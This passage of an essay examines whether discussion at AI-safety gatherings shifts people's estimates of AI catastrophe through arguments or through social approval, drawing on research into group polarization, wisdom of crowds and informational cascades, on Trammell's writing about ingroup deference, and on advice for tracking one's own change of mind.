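Estimates of catastrophe do not show a similar rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked the same question as the tournament, about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Without any assumption about the speed of progress, experts put the chance at 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put it at 12% by 2100. The two panels contain different kinds of experts, so these figures don't show that anyone became less worried, but they also provide no evidence that four years of surprising progress made the typical expert more worried.

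Superforecasters now see a 70% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and experts see a 62% chance. Such an event would fall far short of extinction, but the sceptics of 2023 said that real disasters would change their minds. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic expected to raise their estimate of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, which would still be only about a fifteenth of the worried group's final estimate.

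## Whether groups shift through arguments or through approval

The sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 study spent two months arguing with people who disagreed with them, whereas attendees at many AI-safety gatherings mostly talk to people who already share their concern. Psychologists have studied conversations among like-minded people since the 1960s. They asked about careers, politics and geography rather than AI, but they could assign people to groups at random and control what participants heard, which nobody seems to have done at an AI-safety conference.

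### How like-minded groups move further

In 1961 James Stoner asked people how much risk they would advise someone else to take. In one such dilemma, Helen makes a comfortable living writing westerns and is considering writing a serious novel instead. Participants choose the lowest chance of success, from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10, at which they would advise her to try. Unexpectedly, groups that discussed these dilemmas usually settled on riskier advice than their members had given on average beforehand. Members also gave riskier advice on their own afterwards.

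Other dilemmas had the opposite effect. In one, Roger has two children and a secure but badly paid job, and is considering selling his life insurance to buy shares. Most people advise him to be careful, and become more cautious after discussing it. Discussion strengthens whichever inclination a group's members already had on average, a pattern psychologists call group polarization. Despite the name, the group does not split into two camps.

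Groups may shift because their members hear more arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose five people each know two reasons to fear AI that the others don't, and all know the same one reason not to. Once they have shared their reasons, each knows ten reasons to fear it and still only one not to. Nobody has pressed anyone to agree, but they may have moved away from the truth if there were good reasons not to fear AI that none of them knew.

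The other explanation is social comparison. People want to hold the views their group admires, and in discussion they learn how extreme other members' views are. A newcomer may think her estimate of 15% shows how seriously she takes AI risk, then find at her first dinner in Berkeley that everyone else says 30%. To be as serious as she thought she was, she has to raise her estimate, even if nobody gives her an argument for doing so.

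### Experiments that separate the explanations

Both explanations predict the same shift in a like-minded group. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments on a total of 455 undergraduates, which put similar numbers of people from opposing sides in the same group. The sides should move further apart if people mainly try to live up to what their own side admires, but closer together if they mainly respond to arguments, because each side hears reasons it had not considered.

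The two sides moved much closer together. Some polarization also occurred, but it was small by comparison. Opinions converged less on often discussed topics. People have already heard many of the arguments on these topics, so this result fits the idea that they respond to new arguments.

These results count against the idea that people compare themselves only with their own side. They do not rule out every kind of social pressure, because students who wanted to get along with everyone at the table would also have moved towards the middle.

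In other experiments, people heard arguments without learning where anyone stood, and they still shifted. People also shifted when they learned only what others had chosen, though usually less than after a lively discussion. Levitan and Verhulst (2015) asked people for their attitudes on ordinary survey questions in private, then aloud in a group of people secretly working with the experimenters, then in private again. Participants conformed to the group, and Levitan and Verhulst concluded that merely hearing other views can change attitudes in the long term. Their experiment resembles a party where guests tell each other their p(doom) without giving reasons.

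Even admiration may be partly a response to arguments, or to the belief that someone has them. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* describes two experiments with 122 female undergraduates. The second strongly suggested that people admire an extreme choice because they infer that whoever made it has persuasive reasons. Conference attendees who hear a speaker confidently put the risk at 80% may likewise assume that the speaker knows something they don't. If they raise their own estimates for that reason, they are deferring to the speaker's presumed knowledge rather than seeking approval.

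In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether both persuasive arguments and social comparison were needed to explain group polarization. In 1977 G. Sanders and R. S. Baron held that both were needed, and that arguments helped people make shifts they already had social reasons to make. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replied that arguments alone were enough. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* later summarised 11 experiments, most of them from West Germany, and found somewhat more support for arguments than for social comparison. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, cites reviews from 1976 and 1986 and says both explanations have held up.

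Arguments seem to matter more for questions of fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty, while social comparison seems to matter more for questions of value, such as how long a guilty person's sentence should be. The probability that AI will kill everyone is a question of fact, so these findings suggest that arguments shift people's estimates more than social comparison does. But some people also give a high estimate to show that they belong to the group, which makes the question partly one of loyalty.

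People can also become more extreme by repeating their own views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Stating a view repeatedly made people more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. An attendee who explains her estimate of existential risk to a dozen people over a weekend might therefore raise it even if she hears no new arguments.

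### Like-minded and mixed groups in politics

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed affirmative action, civil unions for gay couples and global warming. The liberals became more liberal on all three, and the conservatives became more conservative.

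*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) reports that the opinions participants gave anonymously also became more extreme and more alike, so they were not just saying what their neighbours wanted to hear. But this doesn't show whether arguments or a desire for approval changed their minds. Someone may sincerely adopt a view because she wants to belong, or because she has heard mostly one side, as people in both cities probably had.

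If any of these questions has a right answer, people in at least one of the cities moved away from it. The same process could occur among people who dismiss AI risk. Sceptics in a computer science department might grow more sceptical by talking to each other, while people in a Berkeley office grow more worried. An outsider who saw only the Berkeley office might conclude that discussing AI makes people worry.

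Even short conversations can have this effect, and people may not notice. In the two experiments in *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion*, people spent 15 minutes talking to four to six others who shared their preference between two presidential candidates. Their attitudes became more extreme, but they underestimated the change because they misremembered their earlier views. If attendees at AI-safety events make the same mistake, surveys that ask whether an event changed their minds will understate its effect. Asking for a probability before and after the event, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard, avoids this problem.

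Like-minded groups don't always become more extreme. Jachimowicz and Puppe, in *Deliberation in group decisions*, used a game in which people decide how to divide money. They varied whether groups were like-minded or mixed, and whether groups had to agree unanimously or adopted the median proposal. Deliberation moderated people's preferences in every condition, most of all among selfish participants. Selfishness may be unusual in this respect, since few people want to defend it aloud, even to others who share it. People at an AI-safety conference aren't embarrassed to say they worry about AI.

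#### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, and his colleagues run deliberative polls, which are meant to avoid one-sided discussion. A representative sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefings that set out competing arguments, and discusses them in small mixed groups with a moderator. Participants also question experts who disagree, then take the survey again.

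In one American exercise, Democrats discussed a proposal for the government to fund a bond for every newborn that would grow in value until the child turned 18. Their support fell from 62% to 21% after they considered the cost, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The exercise covered 26 proposals on which partisans held extreme views. The Gazette's *Finger pushing* reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer on 22 of them, significantly so on 19.

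The fall of 41 points is far larger than any change in the surveys of AI-safety events, and it went against the group's original lean. It fits the experiments with evenly divided groups of students, because each side could hear reasons that its own members rarely gave. But someone has to choose what goes into a balanced briefing, and one that focused on costs would reduce support for almost any expensive programme. Agreement between the parties also doesn't show that they were right.

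Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom in each small group at a nationally representative deliberation, and how well they justified it. Well-justified arguments between people who were directly engaging with each other consistently predicted changes of opinion. Westwood did not randomly assign who heard which argument, so people who were ready to change their minds may have drawn better arguments from others. Still, the finding suggests that the private meetings at EA Global could matter more than the talks, as attendees also report in feedback surveys.

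### Group estimates of distant events

The political studies measured opinions, but a German experiment from the 1970s measured probability estimates. In *Group Influences on Probability Judgments Concerning Social and Political Change*, Lamm and Trommsdorff asked 46 male students at the University of Mannheim how likely each of 14 desirable conditions was to exist by the year 2000. The conditions included peace between Israelis and Arabs and a working week of 30 hours or less for all wage-earners. A few months later, 33 of the students discussed the list in nine groups of three or four. They had up to seven minutes to agree on a joint estimate for each condition, and afterwards gave their own estimates again. The other 13 answered a second time alone.

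Averaged across the conditions, the groups' mean estimates were 19 percentage points from 50% before the discussions. The joint estimates were 28 points away, and the means of the individual estimates afterwards were still 25 points away. But the typical student's estimate did not become more extreme. Individual estimates were about 28 points from 50% before the discussions and 29 points afterwards.

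Both results are possible because a group's average becomes more extreme when a minority joins the majority. Suppose three students put the chance of peace at 20%, 20% and 80%. Each estimate is 30 points from the middle (50%), but their average is 40%, which is only 10 points from it. If the other two persuade the third student to say 20%, the average falls to 20%, which is 30 points from the middle, though no student's estimate is more extreme than before.

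If AI-safety gatherings work like this, they could raise a newcomer's low estimate to that of a typical attendee without making the most worried attendees more worried. Lamm and Trommsdorff also saw signs that members with extreme views had too much influence. The students whom others ranked as most persuasive changed their estimates least, and students with more extreme estimates tended to be more certain of them.

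Group polarization does not clearly predict whether a discussion would raise or lower p(doom). The leaders who attended the summit in February 2026 had a median estimate of 25%. They leaned towards survival relative to 50%, the reference point in Mannheim, so polarization should have lowered their estimates, but they leaned towards catastrophe relative to most AI researchers, so it should have raised them. A critic who blames polarization for high estimates in the Bay Area is assuming that people there compare their estimates with those of outsiders rather than with 50%.

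#### A pull towards pessimism

Discussion might also make people more pessimistic, whatever they thought at first. Lamm, Trommsdorff and colleagues, in *Group Influences on Success Expectancies Regarding Social Influence Attempts*, had 24 groups of three male students discuss 16 tactics for winning someone over, such as offering to work overtime to get a promotion. Half the groups judged how well they could carry out each tactic themselves, and half judged whether it would work for a fictitious Mr A. On a scale from 16 to 112, where higher scores were more pessimistic, the groups judging themselves went from about 74 to 79. The groups judging Mr A went from 73 to 76, a change that could more easily be due to chance. Scores hardly changed among students who thought about the tactics on their own.

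In recordings of 20 of the groups, 63.5% of the arguments were pessimistic, and groups that produced more of these tended to shift further. Students became more pessimistic even about tactics on which their group had started neutral, so polarization cannot fully explain the shift. Lamm and colleagues thought that people discussing a plan may concentrate on the obstacles to it.

Researchers who discuss a plan for controlling superintelligent AI may do the same, since it is often easier to think of ways for a plan to fail than to show that it will work. But when the Mannheim researchers asked about the future of society, estimates did not change systematically for desirable conditions, such as peace in the Middle East, or for undesirable ones, such as worldwide inflation. P(doom) is a forecast about society, but it also depends on whether people's plans succeed, so it resembles both kinds of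 question. The samples were small, and all the students in these two experiments were men at one university.

### Estimates with answers that can be checked

None of these experiments tested whether discussion made anyone more accurate. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) could measure accuracy because it used questions with known answers. In Zurich, 144 students sat in separate cubicles, 12 at a time, and answered six questions about geography and crime, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the average of the group's previous estimates, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They were paid only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to conform.

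When students could see others' answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to fall near the edge of the group's narrower range, so that range could badly mislead an outsider who relied on it.

The typical student must still have improved. When errors are squared, the error of a group's average equals the average error of its members minus the spread of their estimates. Suppose the true answer is 8 and two people guess 4 and 10. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. Each guess is 3 away from the group's average of 7, so the spread, which is also squared, is 9. The group's squared error is 10 minus 9, or 1. If both people then change their guesses to 7, the group's squared error is still 1, but each person's squared error falls to 1.

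Lorenz and colleagues applied this formula to the logarithms of the estimates, because some guesses were many times too large. Since the spread fell sharply and the group's error barely changed, the students' average error must have fallen. Someone who moves towards the average at a conference could likewise improve her estimate without adding to what the group knows. But this depends on the group's average being better than her original estimate, which the researchers in Zurich could check by looking up the answer.

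#### Who listens to whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, controlled who could influence whom by randomly assigning people to a decentralized network with no dominant member, a centralized network built around one member, or a control group. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food (Northwestern University, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*). Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralized networks and less accurate in the centralized ones.

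Influence can improve a group's average estimate if the people who know most change their answers least. Suppose a meal contains 200 calories. Three people guess 100 and a cook guesses 200, so the average is 125. If the other three see that average and move up to 130 while the cook stays at 200, the new average is 147.5. But if the person who doesn't change their answer is wrong, the group can move away from the truth. In a centralized network, everyone watches the same person, so the group's accuracy depends heavily on whether that person is right.

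Nobody can yet tell whether people who refuse to change their forecasts about the distant future know more than others do. In Mannheim, the people who refused to change their answers were the ones others found persuasive. At an AI-safety gathering, a researcher who has put the risk at 90% for ten years may know more than the others, or may just be stubborn.

The effect of prominent people also depends on everyone else's initial estimates. Almaatouq (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experimental datasets covering 4,002 people and concluded that network structure alone is not enough to predict whether influence helps. The published version, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, attributes some of the conflict between earlier studies to differences in people's initial estimates. For example, if nearly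 everyone starts with an estimate that is far too low, a prominent person with a high estimate could improve the group's accuracy. Rob Bensinger believes something close to this about AI risk, while Sempere fears the opposite.

Talking to others can also make people's probability estimates more accurate. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found over two years of forecasting world events that working in teams improved forecasters' accuracy, as did training in probability and a practice called tracking. But those forecasts could be checked against what happened. Someone whose friends persuade her to raise her estimate of human extinction from 5% to 40% may never learn whether she was right to do so, because nobody would be left to check after extinction, and humanity's survival would be compatible with either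 estimate.

Lorenz and colleagues paid their students for accurate estimates, but nobody can do the same for forecasts of extinction. An attendee who conforms faces no penalty if she is wrong, and she may win friends. The experiments on calories and crime therefore show how influence spreads through a group, but not whether that influence makes p(doom) more accurate.

### Conditions at AI-safety gatherings

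The experiments suggest that four conditions matter most: the group's initial lean, the balance of arguments, whether answers are private and whether prominent people are present.

The evidence is strongest for an initial lean. The Harvard audience and the leaders at the 2026 summit both started with risk estimates well above those of most AI researchers. The Curve is less uniform because its organisers deliberately invite people who want AI to develop faster.

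Evidence on the balance of arguments comes mostly from formal programmes. The Munk Debate represented both sides equally, the Harvard talk had one main speaker, and the manager of the ML Safety Scholars course wished it had included more arguments against AI risk. Nobody seems to have recorded ordinary conference conversations and counted the arguments on each side, as Lamm and colleagues did with their students.

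How privately people answer varies a great deal. Attendees at Harvard answered anonymously, but students at University College London raised their hands in front of friends, and guests at Berkeley parties tell each other their p(doom). One reader of Bensinger's survey admitted to giving lower numbers in conversation than in private. An organiser could measure the effect of answering publicly by asking a random half of the attendees to answer aloud and the other half on paper.

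Prominent people such as Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo attend, but their influence is harder to establish. EA Global's thousands of one-to-one meetings look more like a decentralized network than a lecture does, but influence would still be centralized if most attendees were repeating the views of the same few researchers.

The app that attendees use to book these meetings could help organisers test whether arguments or approval change people's estimates. Organisers could ask everyone for a p(doom) before and after a conference and check whether people moved towards the estimates of those they had met. They could also ask attendees to write down the best new argument they heard and where it came from. If people moved just as far after meetings in which they heard no new argument, social pressure or deference would be the more likely cause.

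## Whether a higher estimate formed in a community should be trusted

Organisers could learn exactly why attendees' estimates rose and still not know whether the new estimates were better than the old ones, because people can be right after copying their friends or wrong after weighing every argument carefully. If a newcomer's estimate rose while she was in Berkeley, Bensinger would take the rise as a sign that she had learned something about the danger, while Sempere would attribute it largely to her surroundings.

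People learn very little from a rise in their estimate that they could have predicted. Suppose Priya puts the risk at 10% the night before a conference and fully expects to come home at 20%, because all her friends did. If she thinks the conference will bring her closer to the truth, she should move to 20% now. If she thinks it will sway her whatever the truth is, she should plan to ignore the rise. Either way, she learns nothing new about the risk by coming home at 20%. If she does trust the conference, coming home at 15% should reassure her, because the arguments were weaker than she expected.

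### Counting one argument several times

The effect of evidence is easiest to follow in odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't. Priya's estimate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. At the conference, she hears an argument that she would be three times as likely to hear if AI were dangerous as if it were safe. Hearing it triples her odds to 3 to 9, or 25%.

Four more people then give her the same argument. If she treats each of the five as an independent source, she triples her odds five times in all, to 243 to 9, and her estimate reaches about 96%. But she has heard only one argument, so her estimate should still be fairly close to 25%. People don't do this calculation explicitly, but they can make the same mistake by feeling a little surer each time they hear a familiar point.

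Hearing the same argument from five competent people is some evidence for it, because all five have considered it and none has found a fatal flaw. It is weaker evidence if they all learned the argument from the same essay, or if they came to the conference because they already accepted it.

Two people can also count each other's opinions more than once. A commenter on Philip Trammell's essay *Ingroup deference* calls this a deference cycle. For example, Ann and Ben both start with an estimate of 10%, and each separately finds evidence that justifies 20%. When they compare notes, both should move to 36%, because they now have two pieces of evidence. If they meet again a month later with no new evidence, but each treats the other's 36% as fresh evidence, both will raise their estimates to 74%.

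### Copying conclusions without hearing reasons

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described informational cascades, in which a whole group can settle on a wrong answer even though every member reasons sensibly. A cascade can start when people see what others have concluded but not the private reasons behind it.

Suppose people decide one after another whether the case for high AI risk is sound. Each has studied the question alone, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each announces a verdict without giving reasons. The first two people announce what they concluded from their own study. If both say "sound", the third should agree even if he had concluded otherwise, because two studies outweigh one. Others then can't tell from his verdict what he found, so the fourth person is in the same position. Everyone after that agrees too, however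 many people join.

The first two people will both be wrong 9% of the time. Including groups that disagree at first and settle later, about 16% of groups end up agreeing on the wrong answer. If 100 people had pooled their private findings instead, they would almost never have been wrong. A newcomer who meets twelve people in agreement may be hearing the results of only two people's studies. Starting from even odds, two studies would justify odds of about 5 to 1, while twelve independent studies would justify about 26,000 to 1.

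Nobody in this example wants approval, so a community could remove all social pressure and still have the problem. Exchanging probabilities should help, because a p(doom) gives more information than a yes or no. A listener who knew what each speaker had already heard could work out what that speaker had added. But guests at a party rarely know what the others have heard, and they rarely ask whether a figure is someone's independent impression or has already been adjusted to defer to other people.

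Cascades are also fragile, because people who realise that a consensus rests on two studies will abandon it when modest new evidence appears. The community's worry has lasted through many years of open dispute, so a cascade is unlikely to explain all of it, though it could still explain why a particular newcomer settled on an estimate of 30% rather than 10%.

### People who have engaged with the arguments

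Most people who have studied the case for AI risk in depth are worried by it, but this doesn't show that anyone who studied it properly would be worried too. The economist Trammell explains why in an essay quoted in Noosphere89's *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025). After each round of arguments, the people who found it weak go off and do something else, so only those who found it convincing hear the next round. How convincing each round seems depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance.

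Suppose an argument has ten steps, 80% of listeners accept each step regardless of their view of the others, and people stop listening once they reject one. Of 1,000 people who hear the first step, about 134 reach the tenth, and 107 of them accept it. So four fifths of the people who heard the whole argument believe it, but if all 1,000 had listened to the end, about 893 would have rejected at least one step. Believers also feel more secure than they should, because whichever step a sceptic rejects, most people who have considered it accept it.

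A community could form a higher estimate of AI risk whether or not that estimate is correct. Trammell compares the case for AI risk with the case for Sikhism. Sikh scholars presumably know the arguments about their religion better than anyone, but few outsiders would convert for that reason.

Trammell predicts that most people picked at random and made to hear every argument would remain unpersuaded. The closest studies don't test this, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose its sceptics partly because they were already unpersuaded, and Vael Gates chose most interviewees at random but talked to each for an hour at most.

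#### Replies to Trammell

The best reply comes from Raemon, a commenter on Noosphere89's post. Raemon put off accepting the case for some time, because the arguments were complicated and a clever person could have made them persuasive even if they were false. Over four years Raemon read responses from critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and was struck that they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Raemon was therefore judging the quality of the objections, which can be informative even when the number of believers is not.

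Poor objections are weaker evidence than they seem, because Trammell's process would also produce them if the most capable sceptics left early. Noosphere89 agrees that they are some evidence, but thinks selection is too strong for them to be much. Raemon's point is stronger when applied to critics who stayed. Raemon has since found some who addressed most of the real points, and still thinks none of them showed that AI isn't extremely risky. That is one person's judgement, but poor objections can't explain it.

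Other readers doubted that chance was the main reason people end up as believers. If it were, believers would be people of ordinary judgment who happened to accept every step of the argument, and one more sound objection should persuade many of them. A commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* pointed out that people usually expect true believers in a fringe view to resist such objections, and suspected that systematic biases explain these groups better. In the 2023 study, the worried group's estimates fell only a little after two months of argument with well-prepared sceptics. Either the sceptics had no decisive objection, or the worried participants had not reached their views by chance.

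Another commenter argued that effective altruists study the case for many causes and can't make all of them their top priority, so they must often reject a case after studying it. That would make Trammell's filter weaker among them than among students of a religion. But someone can reject AI as the most important cause and still have a high p(doom), so this argument is weaker for estimates of risk than for choices of career.

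The filter might also be stronger than Trammell supposed. Noosphere89 quotes the writer 1a3orn, who compares some movements to email scammers whose implausible opening story drives away everyone likely to see through the rest. A movement with a weak first argument or an abrasive leader will face fewer good objections to its later arguments, even if nobody in it intends this. A newcomer who hears that no critic has answered the detailed case should ask how many capable critics got that far.

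Peer review partly avoids the problem, because referees have to keep reading after the first step they reject in an argument. AI-safety researchers have built an intellectual world largely separate from academia, and Transformer suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its baggage. Those strengths may include having readers who must continue when they are unconvinced.

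### How the worried came to be worried

In *Ingroup deference*, Trammell asks when a person who knows a community well may trust it more than outsiders do. He starts from Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people who reason correctly from the same starting assumptions, and who both know this about each other, can't keep disagreeing once they both know who gives the higher estimate. One side's greater knowledge therefore can't fully explain a lasting public disagreement, because the less informed person would defer.

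Trammell's example is the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Yudkowsky is worried after thinking about AI risk for decades, which is evidence of danger. But Zuckerberg remains unworried despite Yudkowsky's testimony, which is evidence against it. The more expert we take Yudkowsky to be, the stronger both pieces of evidence become. Someone who dismisses Zuckerberg because he knows less ignores the second piece.

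However, an insider may have seen how people reached their estimates. Trammell imagines a population in which half the people initially give an event a probability of one third and the rest give it one half. A researcher then studies the question. There is an 80% chance that she finds nothing useful, a 10% chance that she finds a reason to raise her estimate by a sixth, and a 10% chance that she finds a reason to lower it by a sixth. She announces an estimate of one half.

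A stranger who hears her estimate of one half can't tell whether she started there and found nothing, or started at one third and found something alarming. The first is eight times as likely, which leaves a one-in-nine chance that she found something. The stranger should therefore raise his own estimate by a ninth of a sixth, or just under two percentage points. A friend who knows she started at one third can be sure she found something, and should raise his own estimate by the full sixth, or about 17 points.

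By this reasoning, a researcher whose estimate rose from 5% to 30% during a year of research is stronger evidence of danger than one who has always said 30%. But the friend in Trammell's example knows that research caused the rise. If the researcher also moved to Berkeley that year, even a close friend might not know how much of the rise came from her research.

Trammell gives estimates of existential risk from AI by people in effective altruism only slightly more weight than other people's estimates. He thinks research explains a little more of their worry than sceptical outsiders would think. But he notes that many were worried before much research existed, and that newcomers who found the idea plausible were more likely to stay. One reader objected that nobody who recommends this kind of modesty has offered a principled way to decide when to act against the judgement of most of the world's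 8 billion people.

### Deferring at a discount

The commenter from 80,000 Hours who deferred to worried experts "at a discount" used a simpler method, forming a fairly high estimate from the experts' arguments and then lowering it to around 5% because of worries like Sempere's.

Such discounts could reward exaggeration, as the commenter saw, and exaggeration could then increase the discount. Once outsiders notice that researchers double their estimates to offset the halving, they may start dividing by four. A researcher could then no longer get them to believe 30%, because that would require an estimate of 120%, and they would take an honest colleague's 30% to mean 7.5%. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that this happens.

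Another commenter had asked why people settle on 5% rather than 0.1%, when the factors behind any prediction about AI are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. A person who is unsure whom to believe could reasonably reach about 5% by seeing a 10% chance that the worried experts are right to put the risk at 50%, and a 90% chance that the sceptics are right to put it at 0.1%. Nearly all of her estimate comes from the first possibility. To get down to 0.1%, she could give the worried experts at most a 1 in 500 chance of being right, even if the sceptics put the risk at zero. But she still has to justify the 10%. If she chose it because it sounds modest, her 5% means little more than "can't rule it out", as that commenter suspected.

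#### A discount that can never fail

Someone who halves every estimate he hears can never go above 50%, even if every expert is certain of disaster. Ignoring people because they are worried is worse. For example, 80 of 100 AI researchers might become worried if the danger were real, but only 20 if it were not. A listener who dismisses everyone who is worried will hear only from calm researchers in both cases, so he can't learn of a real danger from other people. Bensinger warned about this kind of trap.

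How much to discount a community's estimates should depend on how its members formed them, not on how high they are. Five colleagues who read the same essays and eat lunch together deserve less weight than five strangers who reached the same view separately. This is true whether the colleagues work in a Berkeley office where everyone says 60% or in a computer science department where everyone says 0.1%.

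### Checking one's own change of mind

An attendee has no control group for herself, but she can more easily tell learning from conformity if, before the event, she writes down her estimate, the exact outcome and date it refers to, and her main reasons. The experiments on political discussion showed that memory is a poor substitute for a written record. With the outcome written down, she can also check whether she has started counting takeovers as well as extinction. If she also records the estimate she expects to have after the event, she can later see whether anything surprised her.

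Whenever her estimate changes, she should note which argument changed it and where that argument came from, so that she counts it only once even if she heard it in five conversations. If she can't name an argument, she is probably deferring or conforming. Deferring may be reasonable, but she needs to find out how many of the people she is deferring to reached their views independently. Asking them for their reasons also helps prevent a cascade, because it brings out private evidence that a number alone hides. Advisers can help too. In a reply to Sempere's essay, another adviser at 80,000 Hours described trying to explain their reasons for a belief and their confidence in it, and looking for ways to stop people deferring when they shouldn't.

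She should also record her estimate in private, before she hears anyone else's. If she writes 8% in a notebook and says 25% at dinner, the people around her are affecting what she says but perhaps not yet what she believes. A sincere wish to belong could still influence her private estimate.

Finally, she should estimate the risk again after several weeks away. By then, the approval of people she no longer sees should matter less, while a good argument will still be good. Her notes will also help, since she may have forgotten the conversations. In the meantime, she can look for the best reply to the argument that persuaded her, ideally from someone who studied the whole case and remained unconvinced.

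If Priya's estimate falls while she is away from the community, she should examine the fall as carefully as she would a rise, because her friends at home may also reward agreement. She might return from a conference with an estimate of 25% because of one argument, then drift back to 10% after a month among people who find the subject silly. If she still can't find anything wrong with the argument, she has more reason to distrust the fall than the rise.
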